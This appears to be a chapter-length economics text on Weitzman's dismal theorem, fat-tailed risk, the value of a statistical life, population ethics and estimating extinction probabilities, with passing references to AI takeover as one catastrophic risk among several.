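Barro's data don't show how likely losses near 100% are, so modellers have to guess. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that this guess can matter more than anything else in a cost-benefit analysis. He called this result the dismal theorem. He wrote about the climate, but the mathematics applies to any danger that could push consumption towards zero while people are still alive.

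### Thin tails and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution (the bell curve), probabilities fall exponentially or faster as outcomes get more extreme. In a fat tail they fall more slowly. In the Pareto distribution, for example, they fall in inverse proportion to a power of the outcome's size.

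Two distributions can give similar probabilities for ordinary outcomes but very different ones for extreme outcomes. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared a normal and a Pareto distribution for the eventual warming if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. He gave both a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 6°C is 2% under the normal distribution and 6% under the Pareto. The chance of at least 10°C is less than one in a million under the normal and 1.4% under the Pareto.

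### A sum that depends on where it stops

A fat tail dominates the planner's expected utility only if the harm grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks. Suppose utility is u = −1/c, the usual form with γ = 2, and today's consumption is 1. Future consumption will be one half with probability 1/2, one quarter with probability 1/4, and in general 1/2^k with probability 1/2^k. Utility in each case is −2^k, and multiplying by the probability gives −1. There are infinitely many cases, each adding −1, so expected utility is minus infinity.

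A modeller can make the sum finite by assuming consumption never falls below a floor. A floor of one-thousandth of today's consumption leaves about 10 terms in the sum, and a floor of one-millionth leaves about 20, so the choice of floor determines the answer. But if the probabilities are 1/4^k, and consumption otherwise stays at today's level, the terms are −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on. They add up to −1, and the floor hardly matters.

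| Probability of 1/2^k | Floor | Expected utility | Certain consumption that is equally good | Value of a small, sure addition to future consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2^k | One-thousandth | −11 | 9% of today's | 3,070 |
| 1/2^k | One-millionth | −21 | 5% of today's | 3.1 million |
| 1/4^k | One-thousandth | −1.67 | 60% of today's | 11 |
| 1/4^k | One-millionth | −1.67 | 60% of today's | 21 |

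The table raises every outcome below the floor to the floor, which adds one more term to the first two sums. The last column shows the value of a small, certain addition to future consumption relative to the same addition today. This value is more sensitive to low consumption than expected utility is, because when γ = 2 the value of an extra dollar rises with 1/c², while the loss of utility rises only with 1/c. Even with probabilities of 1/4^k, it grows without limit as the floor falls. Weitzman stated his theorem in terms of this value.

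### How uncertainty about the risk fattens the tail

Weitzman's argument can start from a thin tail. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. With consumption today at 1, the growth of consumption between them is Y = ln C, where C is future consumption after any damage from the climate. In present consumption, one extra sure unit of future consumption is worth

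E[M] = β × E[C^(−γ)] = β × E[e^(−γY)],

where E stands for the expected value and β is the weight on future welfare. If Y follows a bell curve with a known average and spread, E[M] is finite. Very low values of Y make an extra unit extremely valuable, but their probability falls even faster.

In practice nobody knows the spread, so a modeller has to estimate it from limited data. The true spread might be much larger than the estimate, so the modeller averages over many bell curves, some of them very wide. Most of the extreme outcomes come from the wide curves. The result is a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve in the middle but has fat tails. With 30 degrees of freedom, or roughly 30 observations, a fall six standard deviations below the average is about 700 times as likely as under a bell curve.

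The probability of a very low Y now shrinks only as a power of Y's magnitude, while the value of an extra unit of consumption still grows exponentially. That growth eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so E[M] is infinite. This happens for any positive γ and β and any finite amount of data. If γ is above 1, expected utility is also minus infinity.

Weitzman assumed a 5% chance that the climate would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1% chance that it would warm by more than 20°C. He based these figures on 22 studies of climate sensitivity, plus an allowance for methane and carbon dioxide released by the warming, and called them wildly uncertain. Scientists have since narrowed the range for sensitivity. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives at least a 90% chance that doubling carbon dioxide leads to between 2 and 5°C of warming. This range makes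 Weitzman's probabilities look high, though it leaves out some of the slow feedbacks he wanted to include.

### A floor based on the value of a life

Weitzman did not think that society should act on an infinite number. He added a floor, D, below which people die and utility is zero, and linked it to the value of a statistical life. Let V be that value divided by a year's consumption. With γ = 2, the utility of being alive is 1/D − 1/c. Someone consuming 1 would lose 1/D − 1 by dying, and an extra unit of consumption is worth 1 to them, so V = 1/D − 1. The floor is therefore D = 1/(1 + V). For any γ above 1, it is

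D = [1 + (γ − 1)V]^(−1/(γ−1)).

For an individual, Weitzman took V to be about 100, which puts the floor at 1% of today's consumption. He thought V should be much higher for civilisation as a whole, and a value of 1,000 puts the floor at 0.1%. Under the dismal theorem, E[M] grows without limit as V rises, for any fixed amount of data. For any fixed V, however, E[M] is finite, and enough data would bring it close to its true value.

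In Weitzman's numerical example, society faces a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With V at 1,000 and γ at 2, it would give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid this. The formula behind that figure is

w = pV/(1 + pV),

where w is willingness to pay and p is the one-off risk. The same 0.5% risk gives a w of 33% if V is 100, and 98% if V is 10,000. This calculation has no fat tail at all, only one catastrophe with a given probability. Everything depends on p multiplied by V, and neither number comes from data on past catastrophes.

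### How narrow are the conditions?

William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built one of the first models to combine the climate with the economy, thought the theorem needed very special assumptions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) replaces Weitzman's distribution with a simpler one, in which the chance of consumption falling below a level c is proportional to a power of c. A fat tail then makes E[M] infinite only if γ is at least as large as that power, as in the example with halving consumption.

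Nordhaus estimated the power from ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got 4.2 for all falls above about 15%, and a separate set of consumption data gave 3.9. Taking 3 as a cautious figure, he concluded that γ would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people's behaviour normally suggests.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus's formula uses the power for the probability density, but he estimates the power for the cumulative probability, which is one higher. With the cautious figure of 3, E[M] is infinite once γ reaches 3, and Barro's model explains much of the return on shares only if γ is 3 to 4. Nordhaus's estimates for the very worst disasters are lower, at about 2.3 to 2.4, though with wide margins of error. Like Barro's, his data include only disasters that left a country with national accounts.

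His argument about policy is stronger. The theorem contains no policies, so no policy recommendation follows from it alone. If nobody can stop the largest asteroids, for example, they are equally bad under every policy and should not affect the choice between policies. The objection is weaker for dangers that people create, such as emissions or AI, because policy can change the probability of the worst outcomes.

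Nordhaus also criticized the utility function. Suppose an asteroid has a tiny chance of hitting the Earth and reducing consumption to zero, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If γ is above 1, the usual utility function implies that we should pay however small the chance is, even if it is 1 in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should.

### Limits on utility and on warming

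One remedy is to limit how much an extra dollar can be worth. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, pointed out that zero consumption usually means death, and that people put a large but finite value on avoiding death. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for warming, each with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C, assuming that warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level and that γ is 2. With no limit, the average value of an extra dollar is 13 times what it would be without warming under the thin-tailed distribution, and infinite under the fat-tailed one.

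Pindyck then capped the dollar's worth at the value it reaches at a chosen level of warming. If that level is 5°C, his formulas give an average worth of about 10 for the thin-tailed distribution and 8 for the fat-tailed one. The thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending because it gives a higher probability to moderate warming, such as 3°C, and the cap limits the influence of the extremes. The order reverses when the cap starts at about 10°C.

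So a fat tail doesn't always justify a stronger policy. But the result now depends on where the cap starts, just as Weitzman's result depends on his floor. If the cap starts only when consumption has fallen to 1%, the fat-tailed average is 63. If it starts at 0.1%, the average is 298. The thin-tailed average is 13 in both cases. Pindyck's damage formula exaggerates this problem at low warming and understates it at high warming. It halves consumption after only 1°C of warming, but doesn't reduce it to 1% until warming reaches 99°C.

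Another option is to assume an upper limit on the warming itself. Christopher Costello and three co-authors proved in 2010 that a finite limit on the uncertain quantity removes the infinite result. Nordhaus proposed a limit of about 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide, based on 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data. Carbon dioxide caused some past warming, but warming also released carbon dioxide, so the relationship in these data should overstate the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature and can therefore serve as an upper limit.

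Even so, the modeller has to decide how bad 12°C would be. In the version of Nordhaus's climate model that Weitzman examined, 12°C of warming reduces output by 26%, which makes an extra dollar worth about 1.8 times as much as usual if γ = 2. Weitzman later proposed a damage function that is almost the same at low temperatures but reduces output by half at 6°C and by 99% at 12°C, where an extra dollar is worth about 10,000 times as much as usual. Both values are finite, but the limit on warming doesn't show which damage function is right.

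### The first dollar and the rest

Another mistake is to assume that because the first small unit transferred to the future has infinite value, every later unit does too. The economists John Horowitz and Andreas Lange argued that E[M] is the price of a very small transfer, whereas real policies involve large ones.

The example with probabilities of 1/2^k shows how much difference this makes. If there is no floor, but people can store goods today and consume the same amount in the future whatever happens, the first unit they store is infinitely valuable. Once they have stored anything, however, future consumption can't fall below that amount, so the next unit has a finite value. If they don't discount the future, they do best to store about 37% of today's consumption. Average future consumption is a third of today's, and they would store 33% even if they knew they would get exactly that average,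 so the fat tail adds only about four percentage points.

This is a good answer to the claim that the theorem requires society to save nearly everything, but it works only if the stored goods survive the catastrophe. If the catastrophe destroys the same share of them as of everything else, expected utility is minus infinity however much people save, so the model can't rank levels of saving. People in the example would still give up almost all their consumption for a policy that removed the danger completely.

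Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, treated an infinite E[M] as equivalent to a willingness to pay 100% of consumption. The two are equivalent in his model if γ is above 1, but not in general. In the example with probabilities of 1/4^k and no floor, E[M] is infinite, yet people would give up only 40% of consumption to remove the risk.

### Changing the welfare function

Kenneth Arrow and Marcel Priebsch proposed a utility function with a lower limit, so that even zero consumption causes only a finite loss. The usual function has no lower limit when γ is 1 or more. To set a lower limit, a modeller has to let risk aversion fall below 1 as consumption approaches zero.

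With such a limit, no probability distribution can make expected utility minus infinity. E[M] can still be infinite, because marginal utility can grow without limit as consumption approaches zero even if utility stays finite, as it does when utility is the square root of consumption. Under Arrow and Priebsch's proposal, removing a catastrophe therefore has a finite value, but a small, sure unit of consumption doesn't always have a finite price. To guarantee a finite price, a modeller needs a limit on marginal utility like Pindyck's.

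Antony Millner, who reviewed the debate, found the objections to the utility function more convincing than those about fat tails or missing policies. He thought a richer version of Weitzman's model could answer those last two objections. But he warned that limiting each person's utility does not guarantee a limit on society's loss. A planner who gives more and more weight to people as they become worse off can still judge a catastrophe to be infinitely bad.

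Millner also objected that the usual welfare functions hold the population fixed, which matters a great deal when consumption is near zero. For someone who consumes $50,000 a year, one-thousandth is $50, and nobody could live on that for long. In most of the outcomes that make the sum diverge, people would therefore be dead. A model should record these outcomes, like the extinction line on the Dallas chart, as a fall in N. The modeller still has to put a value on the lives and the future lost.

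### What is left for cost-benefit analysis

Replying to an earlier version of Nordhaus's critique, Weitzman accepted that real willingness to pay is below 100%, but argued that any finite answer depends on the method used to remove the infinity. He added that Nordhaus used the same utility function in his own climate models. If that function is unreliable at extremes, Nordhaus's recommendation of gradual emissions cuts also depends on an untested choice.

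He then imagined a policymaker who thinks the fat-tailed and thin-tailed models are equally likely to be right. This person should lean towards the fat-tailed one, because ignoring a real catastrophe is far worse than guarding against an imaginary one. The argument is sound if the loss is finite, but if the loss is infinite, a one-in-a-billion chance that the fat-tailed model is right would be enough to determine the policy, and so would a similar chance of any other infinite disaster. Weitzman's advice therefore also needs a floor that keeps the loss finite.

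Nordhaus had hoped that people could learn as the climate changed and correct course before a disaster. Weitzman doubted this, because about 35% of any added carbon dioxide is still in the air after 100 years and about 20% after 1,000. An AI takeover would end the chance to correct course. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, but he compared climate change in detail only with genetically modified crops and asteroids. He considered asteroids less worrying, partly because astronomers have data on their orbits and past impacts, but there is no comparable record for AI takeovers.

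Economists can test whether a model has a tail fat enough for the theorem to apply. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem* (2021), Anthoff and Tol did this for the social cost of carbon, the harm caused by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They estimated the tail index, which measures how quickly the probability of very high costs falls. If the index is too low, the average cost is infinite, and running the model more times never produces a stable average. Two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem, while the third did at low discount rates with most of the estimation methods. Previously published estimates of the cost gave it qualified support. These results follow from the modellers' assumptions and don't measure how likely a real climate disaster is.

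The dismal theorem proves that if the worst outcomes have no known limit and utility falls steeply enough, an analysis will still depend on its assumptions about those outcomes even when there is data on ordinary ones. It does not prove that cost-benefit analysis is useless, that climate change or AI has a fat tail, or that society should spend everything it has on safety.

Nordhaus suggested a practical way to test whether this is a problem for a given decision. For example, a city deciding how far from a fault line to allow building can plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then repeat the calculation for 1,000 years, 10,000 years and so on. If the recommended distance settles down, rarer earthquakes don't matter to the decision. If it keeps growing, the city has to choose where to stop and acknowledge that the cutoff is a choice. A modeller can vary the floor on consumption, the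 value placed on a life, or the damage from extreme warming in the same way.

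## Putting a value on lives and on extinction

When a model represents extinction as a fall in population, the modeller has to decide how much welfare is lost with each person. The utility functions in ordinary growth models don't determine this. With γ = 2, for example, the usual function is u = −1/c, which is negative at every level of consumption. A planner who used this function for the living and assigned the dead a utility of zero would rank death above life for everyone.

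### The value of a year of life

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses the standard repair. He keeps death at zero and adds a constant, ū, to the utility of everyone alive:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

To find ū, he needs to know how people trade life against money. A year alive gives u(c). An extra dollar gives u′(c), the slope of the utility function, so u(c)/u′(c) is the number of dollars worth as much as the year. Dividing by c expresses this value in years of consumption:

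v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

Since u′(c) = c^(−γ), v(c) equals ūc^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1), or ū + log c when γ = 1.

Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, which makes each year worth $250,000. Americans consume about $40,000 per person each year, so v, the value of a year of life divided by annual consumption, is about 6. With today's consumption set to 1, ū must be 6 when γ = 1, 7 when γ = 2, and 6.5 when γ = 3.

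All three versions fit the average American today, but they diverge as soon as consumption changes:

| Consumption per person | v when γ = 1 | v when γ = 2 | v when γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| $40,000 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| $80,000 | 6.7 | 13 | 25.5 |
| $400,000 | 8.3 | 69 | 650 |

If income doubles, a year of life becomes worth about $535,000 when γ = 1 and $1.04 million when γ = 2. People with a high γ therefore become much less willing to risk their lives for money as they get richer.

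Economists can check this against data on how the value of a statistical life rises with income. The formula implies that 1% more consumption should raise it by about 1.2% when γ = 1 and 2.2% when γ = 2. In a 2003 review of the evidence, Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy found a rise of only 0.5 to 0.6%. Comparisons across decades or countries tend to give around 1% or somewhat more, which still fits γ = 1 better than γ = 2. The same γ also has to describe how people invest, but Barro needed a value of 3 to 4 to explain the return on shares.

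The functions also give implausible results for poor people. With γ = 2, utility falls to zero at about $5,700 a year, a seventh of average American consumption, and with γ = 3 at about $11,000. More than half the world's people live on less than $5,700, so the model, taken literally, implies that their lives are worse than death. With γ = 1, the threshold is only about $100 a year, which avoids this conclusion for nearly everyone.

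### A ceiling on utility

When γ is above 1, the consumption term in u(c) is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer. Utility therefore approaches ū but never exceeds it, which economists call bounded utility. This upper limit matters here, whereas the dismal theorem arose because the same function has no lower limit as consumption approaches zero.

With γ = 2, doubling today's consumption adds 0.5 to yearly utility, the next doubling adds 0.25, and the one after that adds 0.125. Today's yearly utility, v, is 6, and even infinite consumption would add only 1 to it, a gain of a sixth. With γ = 3 the maximum gain is a twelfth, and for any γ above 1 it is 1/((γ−1)v) of today's utility. With γ = 1, every doubling adds 0.69 and utility can grow without limit, although consumption would have to reach about 400 times its present level to double yearly utility.

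This ceiling largely determines how Jones's models weigh rapid growth against extinction. It is based on choices people make at ordinary incomes, which are weak evidence about life at a thousand times those incomes. Vast wealth might also buy things that are not for sale today. Jones treats the most important of these, a longer life, separately because the ceiling doesn't limit the utility added by extra years. If the future isn't discounted, living 200 years instead of 100 doubles lifetime utility. When γ = 2, that gain is six times the gain from infinite consumption.

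### Where the $10 million comes from

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from the choices people make about small risks. The Harvard Crimson's *The End of the World As We Know It* cites a police officer who takes a pay cut for a less dangerous beat and consumers who buy smoke detectors or bicycle helmets. If 10,000 workers each demand an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds one in 10,000 to their annual risk of dying, together they receive $10 million for a risk that kills one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure applies to small changes in risk and doesn't imply that anyone would give up their life for $10 million.

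Turning this into a value per year requires more assumptions. Jones divides by 40, which treats all remaining years alike. According to *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, analysts often discount the later years before dividing. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years count as about 23, so each year is worth about $430,000 and v rises from 6 to nearly 11. The evidence on age does not clearly support either method. Studies suggest that people may value a child's safety at about twice an adult's, and that the value for working adults peaks in middle age, but the results are inconsistent.

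The $10 million figure also fails for large risks. Parson (2007) notes in *The Big One* that consistent utility functions give a constant value of life only for risks below roughly one in 1,000. Russian roulette, for example, carries a one-in-six chance of death. At $10 million per life, fair compensation for playing would be about $1.7 million, or $42,000 a year for 40 years, but few people living on $40,000 a year would play for that. In Jones's calibration with γ = 1, such a person would demand about $93,000 a year for life, on top of the $40,000. With γ = 2, no amount would be enough, because the ceiling on utility rules out accepting any risk above one in seven.

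When the chance of extinction is very small, each person's own risk is small too, so the usual value of a life applies. At $10 million a life, eliminating a one-in-a-million chance of everyone's death is worth $10 to each American, or about $3.4 billion to all of them. But this sum covers only what people would pay to protect themselves. Someone who buys a smoke detector expects their children, their country and the rest of the world to carry on if it fails, so their purchase doesn't show how much they would pay to keep all of that in existence.

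### Posner's price for the end of the world

Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, tried to put a price on extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. He valued the loss from a strike by an asteroid ten kilometres wide at $600 trillion. As Parson explains, Posner started with 6 billion deaths, doubled that number to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000.

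Posner got the $50,000 by reducing the usual value of life about a hundredfold for any risk below one in a million. An asteroid two kilometres wide would kill 1.5 billion people, but it is more likely to hit than one that would kill everyone. Its yearly chance of about one in 250,000 is above Posner's threshold, so he valued each of these lives at $2 million and got a total of $3 quadrillion. By his figures, killing a quarter of humanity was five times as bad as killing everyone. Reason magazine reported a similar case from one of his talks, in which he put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion.

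Parson found none of Posner's reasons for the reduction persuasive. Posner argued that studies of risky choices don't cover such tiny risks, but the sums would be a few dollars at most, too small to observe. He also argued that people ignore tiny risks, but they often exaggerate the ones they dread or don't understand. If Posner had used $2 million throughout, extinction would have cost $24 quadrillion, eight times as much as the smaller impact. Nobody could pay that sum, which equals several centuries of world output at its 2004 level, and it makes sense only when multiplied by a small probability.

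### One chance of everyone dying, or many separate deaths

Most of these models treat a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones explains that each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way, and the planner adds up everyone's expected utility. He adds that many people feel the two are different, and that taking this feeling seriously would make society more cautious about extinction.

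Evolution may explain the feeling. The economist Arthur Robson argued in 1996 that natural selection treats risks that strike everyone at once differently from risks that strike individuals separately. Suppose there are two large populations in which every adult who survives leaves two offspring. In one, each individual has a separate 10% chance of dying before reproducing, so the population reliably grows by 80% per generation. In the other, each generation has a 10% chance of being wiped out entirely before reproducing. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the two populations are the same size. But the first will almost certainly survive 50 generations, while the second has only a 0.5% chance of doing so. The animals alive today mostly descend from ancestors that avoided shared risks.

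Later work complicates this argument. In *Evolved attitudes to idiosyncratic and aggregate risk in age-structured populations*, Robson and Samuelson (2019) found that, under some conditions, shared risks to the fertility of older adults slow a population's growth, but shared risks to the fertility of young adults speed it up. In the model in *The evolution of risk attitudes with fertility thresholds* (Robson and Samuelson, 2022), parents need a minimum amount of food or other resources before they can have children, and selection can then produce an arbitrarily strong aversion to shared risks.

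The same reasoning can also imply that people are more impatient. In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, Collins describes a population that each year either doubles or dies out. Its members have descendants only if it keeps doubling. If it does, a child born this year will have twice as many descendants as one born next year, so selection favours having children early. If people inherited this impatience as a high ρ, they would place less value on the distant future and on preventing extinction.

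Evolution can explain why people have an instinct, but that doesn't mean a planner should follow it. Evolution also explains the fear of dangers to one's family or tribe better than it explains the fear of human extinction. Selection works because some groups die out while others survive, and extinction would leave no survivors to pass on the habit of avoiding it.

### A planner who dislikes gambling with history

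A planner can also have a principled reason to avoid shared risks. In *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014) point out that the usual planner is averse to risk in consumption but neutral towards risk in the total welfare of history. If ρ is zero, this planner is indifferent between 1,000 more years of civilisation and an even chance of 2,000 years or none.

They compare this with a cautious planner, who doesn't discount for time but values a history by

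(1 − e^(−εT))/ε,

where T is the total welfare people enjoy before civilisation collapses, and ε measures the dislike of gambles over that total. Suppose that each year of welfare adds 0.001 to εT. The cautious planner would then accept a certain 566 years instead of the even chance of 2,000 or none.

If consumption and the hazard rate, δ, are constant and εu = ρ, the usual planner and the cautious one discount consumption at the same rate. They would then want the same long-run savings and interest rates, so economists can't use those rates to tell which planner better represents society. But if policy can change the hazard rate, the cautious planner would give up 1 + ρ/δ times as much consumption as the usual one for the same small reduction in δ. With ρ at 1.5% and δ at 0.1%, that is 16 times as much. To the cautious planner, extra consumption adds little to a history that is already likely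 to be long, so the planner loses little by giving some up to prevent an early end.

Bommier and colleagues applied both planners to a climate model in which carbon dioxide raises the risk of a permanent collapse that cuts consumption by 85%. In their low-risk case, tripling the carbon in the atmosphere from its pre-industrial level adds 0.01% to the yearly risk of collapse. The usual planner, with ρ at 1.5%, barely changes emissions, while the cautious planner never lets carbon reach double its pre-industrial level. Switching from the usual planner to the cautious one has about the same effect as making collapse 100 times more likely. The difference between the planners nearly disappears when ρ is 0.1%.

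Bommier and colleagues don't claim that the cautious planner is right. The economist Ralph Keeney and others have defended catastrophe avoidance, the preference for a known number of deaths over a gamble with the same expected number. Marc Fleurbaey has argued for the reverse, because a planner may dislike inequality between those who die and those who live. If 10% of people are certain to die, they fare worse than the other 90%, whereas a 10% chance of extinction leaves everyone with the same fate. Fleurbaey's argument is reasonable if only people alive now matter, but much weaker if the planner also values the generations that extinction would prevent.

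### Leaving out the unborn

The simplest approach is to count only people who are already alive. Philosophers call such views person-affecting, because they hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists loses nothing. Extinction would still be a huge loss, which *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* puts at about 247 billion years of life for a world of 7.6 billion people.

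The planner's formula shows how much counting the unborn can add to the loss from extinction. Suppose that the population is constant and faces no threats, and that 2.5% of the people now alive die each year, which gives them an average of 40 more years. Their remaining welfare is worth Nu/(ρ + 2.5%), while the welfare of everyone, born and unborn, is worth Nu/ρ. Including the unborn therefore multiplies the loss by 3.5 if ρ is 1% and by 26 if ρ is 0.1%. Posner's doubling corresponds to a ρ of 2.5%, though he didn't derive it this way.

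Higher discount rates quickly make future lives count for almost nothing. In his Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the economist and minister Andrew Leigh notes that at a 5% rate, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now. He thinks most people would reject that conclusion.

### Counting every future life

On the total view, every future life counts as much as a present one. Matheny (2007) used this view in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* to estimate the value of a defence against asteroids. He supposed that 10 billion people would be alive at any time for another 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, for a total of 16 million billion years of life. If there is a one in a million chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity this century, and a $20 billion defence halves that chance, the defence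 saves an average of 8 billion years of life at $2.50 each. Even if humanity would die out within 1,000 years anyway, each year of life saved costs $4,000, far less than the $250,000 that Americans seem willing to pay.

Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie made a similar calculation for engineered diseases in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), with 10 million billion future years of life at stake. They assumed that $250 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by 1% of its current level. Under their three models of that risk, saving a year of life cost between 12 cents and $1,600.

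In both studies, the results depend more on the number of future people than on anything known about asteroids or diseases. Matheny's two estimates differ by a factor of 1,600 only because he changed how long humanity would otherwise last. The Stern Review's hazard rate implies an average of 1,000 years, which is at the bottom of his range. The total view also counts the loss of future lives as a harm only if those lives would be good on average, and counts it as a benefit if they would be bad.

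### Averages and the views in between

A planner could instead maximise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If another 900 billion would be as well off on average, preventing their existence leaves the average unchanged, and extinction is bad only because it cuts short the lives of people now alive. Extinction lowers the average if future people would be better off than past ones, and raises it if they would be worse off.

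*Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020) studies number-dampened utilitarianism, a family of views between total and average utilitarianism. These views multiply average welfare by a number that rises with population, but less than proportionally. A simple version uses N^β, where N is the number of people who ever live. Setting β to 1 gives the total view, and setting it to 0 gives the average view. In the example with 900 billion future people, survival makes history ten times as valuable when β = 1, about 3.2 times as valuable when β = 0.5, and no more valuable when β = 0.

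Méjean and colleagues used these views to compare climate policies that change the chance of an early extinction. A working-paper version, *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, 2020), reports that the risk of extinction affected the choice of policy more than ordinary climate damage did. A preference for large populations usually favoured the strictest policy, and so did a low aversion to inequality between generations, which γ measures in models like these. The effect of inequality aversion sometimes reversed, because a higher aversion reduces both the welfare people lose by consuming less today and the welfare gained by making extinction less likely, and either reduction can be larger. So how strict a policy should be does not depend only on how much future people matter.

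### Would the population recover?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater than the difference between peace and 99%, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber found that people in Britain and the United States didn't generally consider extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. More did when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences.

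Parfit's argument assumes that the population would recover. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective*, tested this assumption with three models of how many children people have. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. A disaster leaves more land for each survivor, so people have more children until the population returns to its old level. If social norms determine family size instead, a disaster that kills half of humanity leaves every later generation half as large as it would otherwise have been.

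In the third model, by the economists Gary Becker and Robert Barro, survivors of a disaster that spares buildings and machines are richer and can afford more children, but their wages are also higher, so they lose more income when they take time off to raise children. With standard parameters, the population partly recovers if fewer than 13% of people die. If more die, the long-run population loss is proportionally larger than the initial loss.

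To compare disasters, Alexandrie and Eden divide the share of all present and future lives lost by the share of present lives lost. Extinction has a ratio of 1, because both shares are 100%. In the Becker and Barro model, the ratio is highest for disasters that kill about 35% of people. A nuclear war that killed half the population and destroyed half the capital would also have a ratio of 1, because survivors would have the same wages and wealth as before and no reason to change the size of their families. The ratio measures the value of extra spending on prevention only if governments care about present lives alone and have already divided their budgets to save as many of those lives as possible.

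Alexandrie and Eden apply the same logic to saving a single life. Mosquito nets save a life from malaria for about $5,000. Adding $40,000 of capital for each person saved, roughly the world average per person, leaves everyone else's wages and wealth unchanged. The population then stays larger by one part in 8 billion forever. If 10^24 people will live in the future, spending $100 this way adds about 275 billion lives, compared with an earlier estimate of 200 million for spending it on preventing deadly epidemics.

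Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking these numbers literally, since they depend on the Becker and Barro model holding indefinitely. One saved life leads to more than 100 trillion future ones only if nothing ever pulls the population back towards a level set by land, energy or new ways of having children. If that happened within 10,000 years, nearly all the gain would be lost. Extinction, by contrast, is permanent in all three models, so Alexandrie and Eden's argument is more convincing as a warning that some disasters with survivors could do lasting damage than as a case for ranking mosquito nets above preventing extinction.

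## Finding a probability for an event with no record

The models described so far take the chance of extinction as given. Stern's team, for example, chose 0.1% a year by judgement. Economists who want better support for such numbers can look at how long humanity has lasted, how large past disasters were, what experts expect, and how investors price assets that pay out decades from now. This evidence is good for natural dangers and much weaker for dangers from new technology.

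### What 200,000 years of survival can show

If the hazard rate of extinction is a constant δ, the chance of surviving for T years is exp(−δT). A species facing a high hazard would probably not have lasted long, so a long past is evidence of a low hazard. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this to *Homo sapiens*, which has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the natural hazard were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be below one in a million, so they consider a higher rate almost impossible. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would be about 10%, which makes a higher rate unlikely. The genus *Homo* is about ten times as old as our species, so the same 10% standard gives an upper limit of one in 870,000 a year.

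One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation, so they will always find that their species has survived, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors think this bias is unlikely to change their limits, partly because the limits fit the extinction rates of other mammals and the typical lifespans of other human species.

A modeller can usually ignore a hazard this small. With time preference (ρ) at 1% a year, an annual hazard of one in 870,000 lowers the value of a steady future by about 0.01%. Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year is 870 times as high, and humanity could not plausibly have survived 200,000 years at that rate. Nearly all of Stern's hazard must therefore come from dangers that people have created.

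The long record can't be used to measure those dangers, because our ancestors didn't face them. People have survived 81 years with nuclear weapons, which by the same 10% standard rules out only hazards above 2.8% a year. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and even if the chance of extinction had been 44% in each year since, people would have had about a one in ten chance of surviving. If the danger comes only from AI systems more capable than today's, the last four years provide no evidence about it.

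### Extending the curve of past disasters

Another approach extrapolates from disasters that people survived to larger ones. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson noted that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, the fat-tailed pattern of the Pareto distribution. The chance that an event kills more than D people is then proportional to D^(−α). When α is below 1, deaths rise faster than probabilities fall, so most of the expected deaths come from the largest events. Hanson concluded that anyone who worries about wars or earthquakes should worry most about ones that would kill most people on Earth.

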